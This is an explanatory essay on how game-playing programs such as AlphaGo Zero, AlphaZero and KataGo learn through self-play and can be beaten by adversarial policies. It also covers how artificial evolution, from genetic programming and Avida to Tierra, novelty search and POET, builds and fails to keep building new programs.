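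Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. The lab shares its name with OaK (Options and Knowledge), a design in which an agent sets its own sub-problems. The agent learns a skill for bringing about each feature of its situation that matters, then plans with these skills instead of single actions. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton admitted nobody can build this yet and thought human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the founders described their target as a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

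Game programs are odd evidence for these plans. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in a simulator that was fast and exact and always gave a clear result. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is far too complex for any simulator to capture, and they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake." MuZero comes closer to what they want, since it learns how its surroundings respond. But no robot or business can spend ten years on trial and error for each new task, so Oak Lab's systems will have to learn from much less experience than any of these programs did. The games show that the method can discover things when experience is quick and plentiful, and the investors are paying to find out whether it can also do so when experience is slow and costly to gather.

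### What the programs discovered

The clearest record of discovery comes from Go. Professionals know hundreds of *joseki*, standard sequences of corner moves that they consider fair to both sides. DeepMind counted how often such sequences appeared in AlphaGo Zero's self-play during the three-day run. Five that are common in professional play appeared, though no one had shown them to the program.

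AlphaGo Zero abandoned some of the sequences it found. After 10 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence began with a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played a standard version of the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters an opponent's corner three lines from each edge. It later switched to a variation that professionals had not known. Leela Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, changed its play in a similar way. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version* shows a simple reply to the same invasion appearing about a third of the way through training, peaking at two-thirds, and then giving way to a more complicated one.

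The way the program played whole games also changed during training. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that in a game from the third hour, the program greedily tried to capture stones, much like a human beginner. By the nineteenth hour, its play showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. It learned about ladders surprisingly late. A ladder is a zigzag chase that can cross the whole board, and people learn it in their first lessons. People can read one easily because every move is forced. A network built to detect local patterns has no such shortcut, which may be why the program took so long to learn them.

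After three days of training, the network's top-ranked move matched the professional's in 49.0% of positions from professional games. The larger network reached 51.3% after 40 days, and a network trained on human games reached 54.3%. A typical position has a couple of hundred legal moves, so the self-taught networks' agreement with professionals was remarkably high given that they were trained without human games. This suggests that much of what professionals believe about Go is true of the game and not just a custom.

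Some of what human players knew about Go was only custom. Textbooks had long disapproved of the 3-3 invasion early in the game because they held that it gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. DeepMind (2017) reported that April, six months before it announced AlphaGo Zero, that AlphaGo was playing the move early and that it proved sound. That version of AlphaGo had started from human games, so a program that begins with human examples can still go against them later if it goes on to learn from its own play.

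In chess, AlphaZero found all 12 openings that people play most, and used each of them often at some stage of its training. The frequency matters because a program that begins with random moves will play almost any short sequence at least once in 44 million games. DeepMind also started matches against Stockfish from each of these openings, and AlphaZero won them convincingly.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero, and new ones

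A program's moves don't show whether it has anything like the concepts people use to explain them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They took positions from human games and computed a number for each of many concepts, such as king safety or material balance, mostly with formulas from Stockfish. They then recorded the network's activity for the same positions and used a linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of that activity can predict the number. They repeated the test for each layer and for networks saved at different points in training to see where and when each concept appeared.

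Many of the concepts became easier to predict as training went on, although nobody had given AlphaZero any of them. It first learned roughly what the pieces are worth, arriving close to the values in beginners' books, where a rook is worth five pawns and a queen nine. It then picked up basic opening knowledge in a short burst, followed by a long period of refinement. Early human players nearly all opened by moving the king's pawn and tried other first moves over the following centuries, whereas AlphaZero started with every first move and gradually narrowed its choices.

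A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it, and it can find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) addressed the second limit in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* by searching AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that separated the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected, without naming any concept in advance. To filter out meaningless patterns, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed a pattern strongly, and kept the pattern only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also discarded patterns that the network's activity on human games could already account for.

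Four grandmasters, including former world champions, worked on puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Each tried to solve some, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first. Four people are too few to measure the size of the effect, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to the program's style. But experts at this level had little left to learn from ordinary puzzles, so the result is decent evidence that AlphaZero has chess knowledge that people lack and can learn.

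### Losing to a circle

Tesauro's worry about self-play applies even to superhuman programs, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo with a program that trained against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The attacking program used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

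The first attack exploited a technicality in the scoring rules, and critics dismissed it as a trick. The researchers blocked it and trained again, and the second attack won by capturing stones. The attacker sets up a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses a huge group. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

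The attacker is a poor Go player that ordinary amateurs beat. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats a champion is probably at least as good as the champion, which is false here. A person can also exploit the weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the plan and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server.

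Self-play probably left the gap because such rings hardly ever arise between two copies of KataGo. The obvious remedy is to put them into the training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, and each time trained a new attacker against the result:

- KataGo's developers had added hand-made positions with rings to its training. The new attacker won 91% of games.
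- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for several rounds. The new attacker won 81%.
- They replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case convolution was to blame. The new attacker won 78%.

The first two defences protected KataGo against the attacks it had trained on. But most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, which a person who had understood the original would have recognised. KataGo had learned to avoid particular examples without learning the general pattern. Go is also a fairly easy case for such defences, because the rules are exact and the program starts out so strong.

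### Changing the rules

People who know Go can immediately play on a board of another size or try to lose on purpose. Marcus doubted that AlphaGo Zero could do either without retraining from scratch. He had no experiment to cite, but the network's design supports him on board size. Its last layer for choosing moves produces 362 numbers, one for each point of a 19 × 19 board and one for passing, so it has no outputs for the extra points on a larger board. The value v is also tied to one set of rules, because it predicts who will win when White receives a fixed number of extra points. If that number changes, some wins become losses.

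DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each of its three games. To see how chess would play under nine altered sets of rules, such as a ban on castling, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch for each set (*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, 2020). This was practical because training took hours and needed no human games, which would not have existed for most of the variants. But the new training made no use of what AlphaZero had already learned about ordinary chess, most of which still applied.

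KataGo uses a single network to play on boards of many sizes and under several versions of the rules. Wu made this possible by making the network's layers independent of board size and by mixing sizes and rules during training. This flexibility also came from learning, but only because Wu had decided in advance what should vary.

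## How variation and selection build working programs

AlphaGo Zero and its successors each improve a single network by correcting its predictions. Artificial evolution instead works with a population of programs and requires only that the computer can run and rank them.

### The loop

A typical run goes like this:

1. The computer generates a starting population, often hundreds or thousands of random programs.
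2. It runs each program on the task and records its score, or fitness.
3. It chooses parents, favouring high scores. In tournament selection, a common method, it draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them.
4. It copies the parents with small random changes, called mutations.
5. It makes some of the children by combining parts of two parents, which is called recombination or crossover.
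6. The children replace some or all of the old population, and the computer returns to step 2 until a program scores well enough or time runs out.

If only the best program had descendants, the population would soon consist of near-copies of it, and crossover would have no differences to combine. Small tournaments give weaker programs a chance to become parents, which keeps the population varied but slows its progress.

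*A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists five decisions that people make before the loop starts: the inputs and constants that programs may use, the basic functions they may apply, the fitness measure, settings such as the size of the population, and the rule for stopping and picking a result. These decisions limit what can evolve. For instance, if the functions don't include multiplication or any way to repeat a step, selection can't produce a program that multiplies two arbitrary numbers.

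### Changing a program without breaking it

Random changes to ordinary source code usually stop it from running, because one missing bracket is enough to break it. The designer therefore needs a way of writing programs that keeps changed copies valid.

John Holland of the University of Michigan, who developed the genetic algorithm in the 1960s and 1970s, used fixed-length strings of symbols, usually zeros and ones. A string of 38 bits could represent a choice of Samuel's 38 checkers features, with a 1 for each feature included. Mutation flips a bit. Crossover cuts two strings at the same point and swaps the ends. Both operations always produce a valid string, because every string of 38 bits stands for some set of features. But fixing the length also means deciding in advance how large a solution can be.

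John Koza, an American computer scientist, removed that restriction with genetic programming, which evolves the programs themselves. Genetic programming stores each program as a syntax tree instead of as lines of code, as Koza and Poli explain. A tree has a function at each branching point and an input or a constant at the end of each branch. In the tree for x × (x − 1), the multiplication sign is at the top, with x on one branch and the smaller tree for x − 1 on the other.

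Crossover swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another. Suppose the task is to find a formula that gives 3, 8 and 15 when x is 1, 2 and 3, and that fitness depends on the total error over these three cases. One parent is x × (x − 1), which gives 0, 2 and 6, a total error of 18. The other is (x + 2) + 3, which gives 6, 7 and 8, a total error of 11. If crossover swaps (x − 1) with (x + 2), the children are:

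- x × (x + 2), which gives 3, 8 and 15, with no error
- (x − 1) + 3, which gives 3, 4 and 5, a total error of 14

Both parents were poor, but one had the right overall form and the other contained the missing piece. This cut was lucky, because most crossovers make children worse than their parents. The children still run as long as every function accepts whatever any other function can return. Designers arrange this by choosing compatible functions and patching the exceptions, such as by making division by zero return 1.

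### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, made one of the earliest attempts to have a computer write its own programs at IBM in the summer of 1957, and published the first results in 1958. He simulated a very simple computer called Herman, whose programs consisted of 64 instructions. Any pattern of bits was a valid instruction, so every program ran, but the trouble was that a program could run and still be useless. One part of the system, Teacher, set a problem and checked whether Herman had solved it, and another, Learner, changed the program. One of the problems was to take two bits, compute their AND (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0), and store the answer in a given place.

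Learner tried many programs. For each of the 64 locations, it recorded which of the competing instructions had most often been part of a successful program, and it favoured that one in later trials. Herman learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times as long as picking whole programs at random would have taken. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, Friedberg thought he was about as far from his ultimate goal as the first person to notice a comb attracting paper was from radio.

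Learner's main fault was how it assigned credit. An instruction that fetches a number is useful only if a later instruction uses that number, so the same instruction can be essential in one program and harmful in another. Its average record over many programs is therefore a poor guide to its worth in any one of them. Learner also changed only one instruction at a time. Nearly all programs that differ from a failing one by a single instruction fail in the same way, so the machine spent its time moving between similar failures, while random guessing started afresh with each attempt.

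In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) tried to repair the method. They compared machines with and without instruction scoring and concluded that scoring could help. The evidence was weak, because even the improved machine was slightly slower than chance, and the changes may have helped only by making the search more random. They had more success splitting a problem into parts and solving them in order.

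### How quickly a better variant spreads

Later evolutionary methods avoid the problem of dividing credit by scoring and copying whole programs. If a program does well, its instructions are passed on together, including the ones that contributed nothing. A simple equation describes what happens next. Let p be the fraction of the population that carries some variant, w the variant's fitness (here, the average number of copies it leaves), and w̄ the average fitness of the whole population. In the next generation the fraction is

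p′ = p · w / w̄

Suppose the variant starts as 1 in 1,000 and leaves 10% more copies than the rest. If the others have fitness 1, then w = 1.1 and w̄ = 0.001 × 1.1 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.0001. After one generation, p′ is only about 0.0011. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. The variant makes up about 10% of the population after 50 generations. It reaches half after about 73, because 1.1⁷³ is about 1,050, and 99.9% after another 73.

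The equation describes averages, but chance matters a great deal while a variant is rare. If a variant with this advantage starts as a single copy in a large population, and the number of copies each individual leaves varies at random in the usual way, the variant dies out about 82% of the time. A good change therefore often has to arise several times before it lasts.

### Why small steps have to pay

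Selection can spread a variant only once it exists, so random change must be able to produce it in a feasible number of attempts. Suppose a program is 100 bits long and only one setting of the bits is right. Guessing all 100 bits at once at random takes about 10³⁰ attempts on average, or 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second.

Now suppose the score is the number of correct bits, and the search flips one randomly chosen bit at a time, keeping the change whenever the score rises. A random start has about 50 wrong bits, and the search corrects them all after about 450 flips on average. The number of possible settings is the same as before, but the search is faster because it keeps each correct bit while it looks for the next one, so the waiting times add up instead of multiplying.

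This works only if each step raises the score when it occurs, before the later steps exist. If the score stayed at zero until all 100 bits were right, selection could not favor variants that had more of the bits right. Herman was in much the same situation, since Teacher reported only success or failure.

The example is too easy, because counting the correct bits requires already knowing the answer. A more realistic score is based on what a program does. It is then uncertain whether partial solutions will get any credit, and whether they will lead towards a full solution.

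### Avida

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested this question in Avida, a software world that followed an earlier one called Tierra. Avida contains self-copying programs, which they called digital organisms. An organism's genome is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26, and it reproduces by copying itself one instruction at a time. During copying, each instruction had a 1 in 400 chance of changing into another, and each new genome had a 1 in 20 chance of gaining an instruction and the same chance of losing one.

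The researchers wrote the ancestor by hand with 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each population started with 3,600 identical copies of this ancestor and stayed at that size because each offspring replaced a neighbour or its own parent.

The organisms competed for energy, which in Avida means the right to execute instructions. An organism with more energy runs faster and leaves more copies. It could earn more by reading in 32-bit numbers and putting out the correct result of a logic function. Only one of the 26 instructions performs any logic. It is called nand, and it returns 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The organisms had to build every other function from nand and instructions that move numbers around. Rewards doubled with each additional nand that a function needs:

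| Logic functions | Fewest nand operations needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, short for "equals", returns 1 wherever its two inputs match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it took 19 instructions. No single mutation to the ancestor could produce even the easiest function in the table.

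The researchers ran 50 populations under these conditions, each for the equivalent of about 16,000 ancestral generations, and 23 of them evolved EQU. Avida keeps a complete record of ancestry, so the researchers could trace how it evolved. In one population they examined closely, EQU arrived at the 111th step from the ancestor, counting only generations in which a child differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The first organism with EQU had 60 instructions. When the researchers blanked them out one at a time, they found that 35 were essential to EQU, and 22 of those were also needed for simpler functions. The last mutation completed a mechanism whose other parts were already in place, many of them because they did something else useful.

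One of the harmful steps was also essential. The mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had that genome. When the researchers reversed the mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, it lost that ability. A search that rejected every drop in fitness would have missed this route, which is a good reason to let some weaker programs reproduce.

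The researchers then withdrew the reward for one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 different combinations, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, so no particular simpler function was essential. Overall, it evolved in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), compared with 46% when every function was rewarded, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. But when the researchers rewarded only EQU, none of 50 new populations evolved it, even though they produced more genomes than the original populations, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million.

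Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding functions that lead to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such useful intermediates. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts that complex features can evolve at all. But the researchers chose the nine related functions and set larger rewards for the harder ones, although they left the organisms to find out how to compute them. We can't tell from Avida how often an arbitrary hard task has useful intermediates like these.

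### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, asked which tasks have such a staircase. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, imagines an organism that has to respond correctly to many combinations of conditions, such as which proteins are present in a cell. There is an ideal rule f and the organism's current rule r, each of which gives +1 or −1 for every combination x. The performance of r is

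Perf(r) = Σ f(x) · r(x) · D(x)

where D(x) is how often the combination x occurs. A rule that is always right scores 1, one that is right half the time scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if mutation and selection can reliably get close to any ideal rule in it from any starting point. The population, the number of generations and the number of experiences must also stay manageable, which means that they may grow like some fixed power of the number of conditions, but not exponentially.

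Some rules pass this test. Suppose an organism should ideally switch on a gene when proteins 1 and 4 are both present. Each protein is present half the time, independently of the others. An organism that instead switches the gene on when proteins 2 and 3 are both present scores 0.25. A mutation that swaps 3 for 1 raises its score to 0.5, and another that swaps 2 for 4 raises it to 1. With n proteins there are only about n² ways to add, drop or swap one, so a population of reasonable size can try them all. Valiant proves that such "and" rules are evolvable under these conditions, however many proteins the ideal rule involves.

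Selection cannot find a parity rule by gradual improvement. Suppose a gene should switch on when an odd number of proteins 1, 3 and 4 are present. An organism that counts only proteins 1 and 3 responds correctly exactly half the time, because the presence of protein 4 reverses the correct answer. It therefore scores 0, as does an organism that counts any other wrong set, so selection cannot favor a set that is nearly right. With 50 proteins, there are about 10¹⁵ sets to try.

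A learner that can look at individual cases does not have this difficulty. Each case gives an equation about which proteins count, and a little over 50 cases are usually enough to identify them all by ordinary algebra. Valiant concludes that evolution is a strictly weaker form of learning. It belongs to a class of methods called statistical query algorithms, which *Review of Probably Approximate Correct, by Leslie Valiant* says may use statistics about the cases but no information about any individual case. In Valiant's account, evolution is more limited still, because it can use only one statistic, the total score.

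Ordinary training of neural networks also tends to struggle with large parity problems, because it too works mostly from averages over many cases. This weakness is therefore no reason to prefer a neural network, but it shows that some tasks with short, simple solutions are out of reach for selection, even with an accurate score and a great many trials.

Whether evolution can produce a program for a task may depend on where it starts. Valiant suggests that biological evolution proceeds in stages, each toward a target that the environment and the results of earlier stages have made evolvable. The Avida experiments fit this description well. The function EQU was too far from the ancestor to evolve directly, but it was one or two mutations away from organisms that already performed several simpler functions.

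### How much information selection takes in

The physicist David MacKay used information theory to study how fast a population can gain information through evolution. In his 1999 model, a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. MacKay found that the population gains at most about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination.

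Suppose that a genome has a million bits and that each individual starts with about half of them good. If the good bits are scattered at random, their number varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 500. The better half of the population then averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 400 good bits in one generation. Recombination reshuffles the survivors' bits and restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection gains nearly as much. The population reaches a perfect genome in about 2,000 generations, compared with at least 500,000 at one bit per generation.

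Without recombination, a population loses most of the information it could have gained through selection. When two good mutations arise in different individuals, their lineages compete, and if one takes over, the other's mutation disappears. Recombination can put both mutations into the same descendant. In *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, Andrews and Salzberg extended MacKay's models to genetic algorithms to help explain when these algorithms should outperform methods that improve a single candidate by small random changes.

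The model's weak point is its assumption that every bit contributes to fitness independently, which is rarely true of programs. In the Avida genome described above, removing any one of 35 instructions destroyed EQU, and a child with half of one such mechanism and half of another would probably have neither. Watkins, in *Precision of adaptation*, also argues that sexual populations can take in far more information than asexual ones, but adds that they need "distributed genetic codes" to use this capacity. So √G is best read as what recombination can achieve when a solution consists of many small, separate improvements.

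Avida's organisms do not recombine, so by MacKay's estimate each population gained at most about one bit of information per generation. That rate was more than enough for the task, because a genome of 50 instructions, each one of 26 possibilities, holds only about 235 bits, and the populations had thousands of generations. When only EQU was rewarded, the populations failed because every organism that could not perform it got the same score.

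The rate at which a system gains information matters much more for large systems. Each human move that AlphaGo learned from could supply up to 8.5 bits, since its network had 362 possible outputs. The 30 million positions it trained on could therefore have supplied up to 255 million bits, although the true figure is lower because many moves are predictable. An evolving population that gained one bit per generation would need up to 255 million generations to gain as much, and each generation requires running every program in the population.

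Training by gradients also gets more information from each measurement than mutation does. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight in a network, showing how a small change to that weight would alter the error. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, takes about three times as much computation as running the network once, even if the network has a million weights. Testing a mutation shows only whether one random combination of changes raised or lowered the total error.

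### When evolution is the better choice

Gradient training needs a system whose output changes smoothly as its weights change. Evolution is useful where this condition fails. A program either contains an instruction or doesn't, so there is no gradient to follow. The number of parts in a machine and the wiring of a circuit also change in discrete steps. Reinforcement learning can use a score that has no gradient, such as the result of a Go game, but it usually still relies on a network that it can adjust smoothly. Evolution doesn't need such a network, and it can change the size and shape of a solution during the search.

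NASA engineers used artificial evolution to design a radio antenna for a small spacecraft. A computer could simulate how well any bent piece of wire would work as an antenna, but nobody had a formula for working out the best shape from the requirements. The evolved antenna looked like a crumpled paper clip, and it met the mission's requirements.

Evolution is also easy to spread over many computers, because each one can score its own candidates and report only the results. It ends with a whole population, which helps when people want several designs to choose from or when two goals conflict, such as low weight and high strength. Some methods, such as novelty search, even reward candidates for being different instead of for performing well.

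Gradient training is nearly always better than evolution for adjusting the weights of a large network on a task with plenty of examples. Designers can also combine the two methods, using evolution to choose a network's structure and gradient training to set its weights.

Genetic programming produced good formulas, circuits and short programs but never scaled up to ordinary software, even though source code seems ideal for evolution because it has no gradient and a computer can test it automatically. Most random changes to a long program damage it, and the few that help become harder to find as the program grows. For this reason, some researchers now have language models propose the changes instead.

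## Why artificial evolution stalls, and attempts to keep it going

In Avida, people chose which logic functions to reward. A fixed score like this builds in the designer's idea of success, and once programs score as high as they can, selection no longer favours new variants. Biological evolution has produced new forms for billions of years without such a score, so some researchers have left it out. Their programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, so which ones leave the most copies can change whenever the programs around them change.

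### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra on this principle (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). He placed a single hand-written program of 80 instructions in a block of memory that held 60,000. The program found its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns, calculated its length, requested a free block of that length, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then ran as a separate program. When the memory was 80% full, with about 375 programs, a routine called the reaper began removing some to make room. It usually removed the oldest first, but programs that made errors could be removed sooner. Variation came mainly from random bit flips, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

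Ray designed this world so that programs could evolve easily. Its machine language had only 32 instructions, and programs found code by its marker pattern instead of its numerical address. A program could write only to its own memory but could read and run any other program's code. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) calls the write protection critical to Tierra's long runs, because programs in an earlier system, Core War, could overwrite one another.

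Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour. One arose from a single flipped bit that turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant so measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but when one searched for the copying marker, it found the marker in a complete program in neighbouring memory and ran that program's copying routine.

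Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Next came programs that Ray called hyper-parasites. They let a parasite run their copying routine but replaced its record of its own location and size with theirs, so the parasite copied them from then on. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. The surviving programs were closely related, and some evolved into programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to others of their kind. Cheats of 27 instructions then settled between these cooperators and took over their processor time.

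Ray also switched mutation off to study how the programs affected one another. When he started with complete programs of 20 different sizes, only the eight smallest sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite, were left after 35 million. In that comparison, parasites preserved variety that competition would otherwise have removed.

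Ray wrote the rule that let programs run each other's code. Under that rule, a single mutation could turn the ancestor into a parasite, although nobody had written one.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Whereas Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself, *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In the paper's main language, an extension of the minimal language Brainfuck, ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions for moving pointers, adding or subtracting one, copying a byte and looping. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined random pairs of programs, ran each pair as one program, and split it again, without scoring the results. Code and data share the same bytes, so a program could rewrite itself or its partner.

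To detect self-copying programs, the researchers measured the soup's "high-order entropy":

H − C/n

H is the information per byte when each byte is considered separately, C is the size of the soup after compression, and n is its length before compression. Random bytes have an H of about 8 bits and don't compress, so the measure is about zero. If copies of one program fill the soup, H can be as high as 6 bits, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the measure is high. The researchers also tagged every byte with its origin, and in one run they used the tags to trace the takeover back to the program where the first self-copier appeared.

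They compared several kinds of run:

- In 1,000 ordinary runs of 16,000 epochs, self-copiers took over about 40% of the time.
- Without random mutation, they took over about as often. With the pairings also fixed in advance, the figure was about 50%.
- In runs of only 128 epochs, they took over 3 times in 1,000.
- In runs of 128 epochs that started with one hand-written self-copier, they took over 22% of the time.

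The short runs show that lucky starting programs cannot explain most of the takeovers, and the runs without mutation show that random bit flips are not necessary. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. They never saw one arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, much longer than the first ones to appear in other languages.

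Members of the same Google team have since qualified that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that tests each program directly, checking whether it still produces copies after five generations next to random data. This let them distinguish the first appearance of a self-copier from its spread.

| How new programs arise | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
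|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs and modify each other | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 made more common | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can line up the reading and writing positions in the two programs. The two fastest methods therefore rely on some human knowledge of the language, and interaction beats completely blind sampling. But the small hint of which bytes are instructions was enough to make random sampling about ten times faster than interaction. Interaction matters more once a self-copier appears, since the self-copier cannot spread through the soup without it.

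### Why the novelty runs out

Tierra's longest runs suggest that its evolution was not open-ended, although Ray thought it was. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and more complex behaviour without a fixed end. When the rules favoured neither large nor small programs, program sizes stayed near 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. They then jumped to between 400 and 800, and Ray never saw a population move beyond that range and stay there. One run that favoured large programs produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions, but length is a poor measure of complexity. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says that Tierra and Avida both produced a rich variety of organisms at first, "yet ultimately peter out".

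Copying errors limit how complex a program can become. At Tierra's usual mutation rates, 92% to 97% of copies of an 80-instruction program have no errors. For a 1,000-instruction program, only 37% to 67% do. Two of Ray's populations died out after their programs grew to about this size, probably because too few offspring still worked.

Evolution in a fixed environment also runs out of problems to solve. In Tierra, a program that copies itself quickly and withstands its neighbours has little else to get better at. Opponents can make a task harder, but they don't introduce new tasks. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue that no amount of competition at Go will produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics.

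Populations lose variety too, as Tierra's did when the hyper-parasites won, and selecting by a fixed score speeds up the loss. If the score is misleading, the whole population can get stuck at a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you have to push them together first, so a score based on how far apart your fingers are would reject the necessary first step.

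### Rewarding novelty

Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to ignore the goal and reward each individual for behaving differently from earlier ones. Their method, novelty search, scores a behaviour x by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

The neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were novel when they appeared. The archive keeps the search from counting rediscovered behaviours as new.

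Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends that led close to the goal. Evolution shaped the neural network that steered each robot. The ordinary version scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal, while novelty search scored it by how far it finished from where others had finished. On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the ordinary version in 3. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so the ordinary score was no better than random selection.

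The result depends on the maze being enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could reach new places indefinitely by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the ordinary score in 2. The researchers had also defined behaviour as the robot's final position, which was exactly what mattered for reaching the goal. For a task such as writing software, it is much harder to say which differences matter, and programs can differ in far more useless ways.

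Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with performance. They keep an archive divided into niches, such as different ways of walking, and store the best solution found so far in each. A changed copy of one solution can replace the stored solution in any niche where it performs better. One such system, the Innovation Engine, evolved images that a neural network recognised as particular kinds of object. The ancestors of a successful image had often been the best examples of a seemingly unrelated object, and a search aimed only at the final image's object would have discarded them.

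These archives protect variety and make use of accidental discoveries. But people usually define the niches in advance, and the problems don't change, so an archive can eventually fill up.

### Changing the tasks along with the solvers

POET, which Wang and colleagues developed at Uber, creates new tasks while it trains programs to solve them. Each task is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own neural network to control the walker. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats three steps:

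1. It makes new courses by randomly changing ones that their walkers can already handle. It discards those on which the walker scores below 50 or above 300, and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest.
2. It improves each network on its own course.
3. It tries networks from other courses and replaces the current one if another does better.

When Wang and colleagues trained new networks directly on three of POET's hardest single-obstacle courses, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where 230 counts as success. A fall lost the walker 100 points, so the walkers learned to stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle. The researchers also tried raising the difficulty step by step towards a target course, with as much training as POET had used. This often solved the easiest target courses but could not match POET on the harder ones.

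Without transfers between courses (step 3), POET solved none of the courses in the most difficult category. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle on its knees and stopped improving. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. When POET moved the standing walker back to flat ground, it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling one after the same amount of training.

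The comparison favours POET somewhat, because the researchers picked the test courses from those it had already solved. POET isn't guaranteed to reach a goal that someone sets in advance. But the experiments do show that some skills are easier to learn through other tasks than by direct practice, even when that practice gets gradually harder.

The original POET was bound to run out of novelty because five types of setting, such as stump height and gap width, described every course. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these settings with small neural networks that can generate much more varied terrain. It also measured novelty without listing features of the terrain. A course counts as new if the existing walkers rank in a new order on it. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised is inefficient on flat ground but may do best among tall stumps. The measure could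 apply to almost any kind of task, although the experiments used only obstacle courses.

### Competition that creates its own lessons

Opponents that learn can also supply new problems, as they do in self-play. But Lehman and Stanley list several ways this competition stalls in evolutionary systems. Both sides can settle for mediocre play, they can cycle through the same strategies, or one can get too far ahead of the other.

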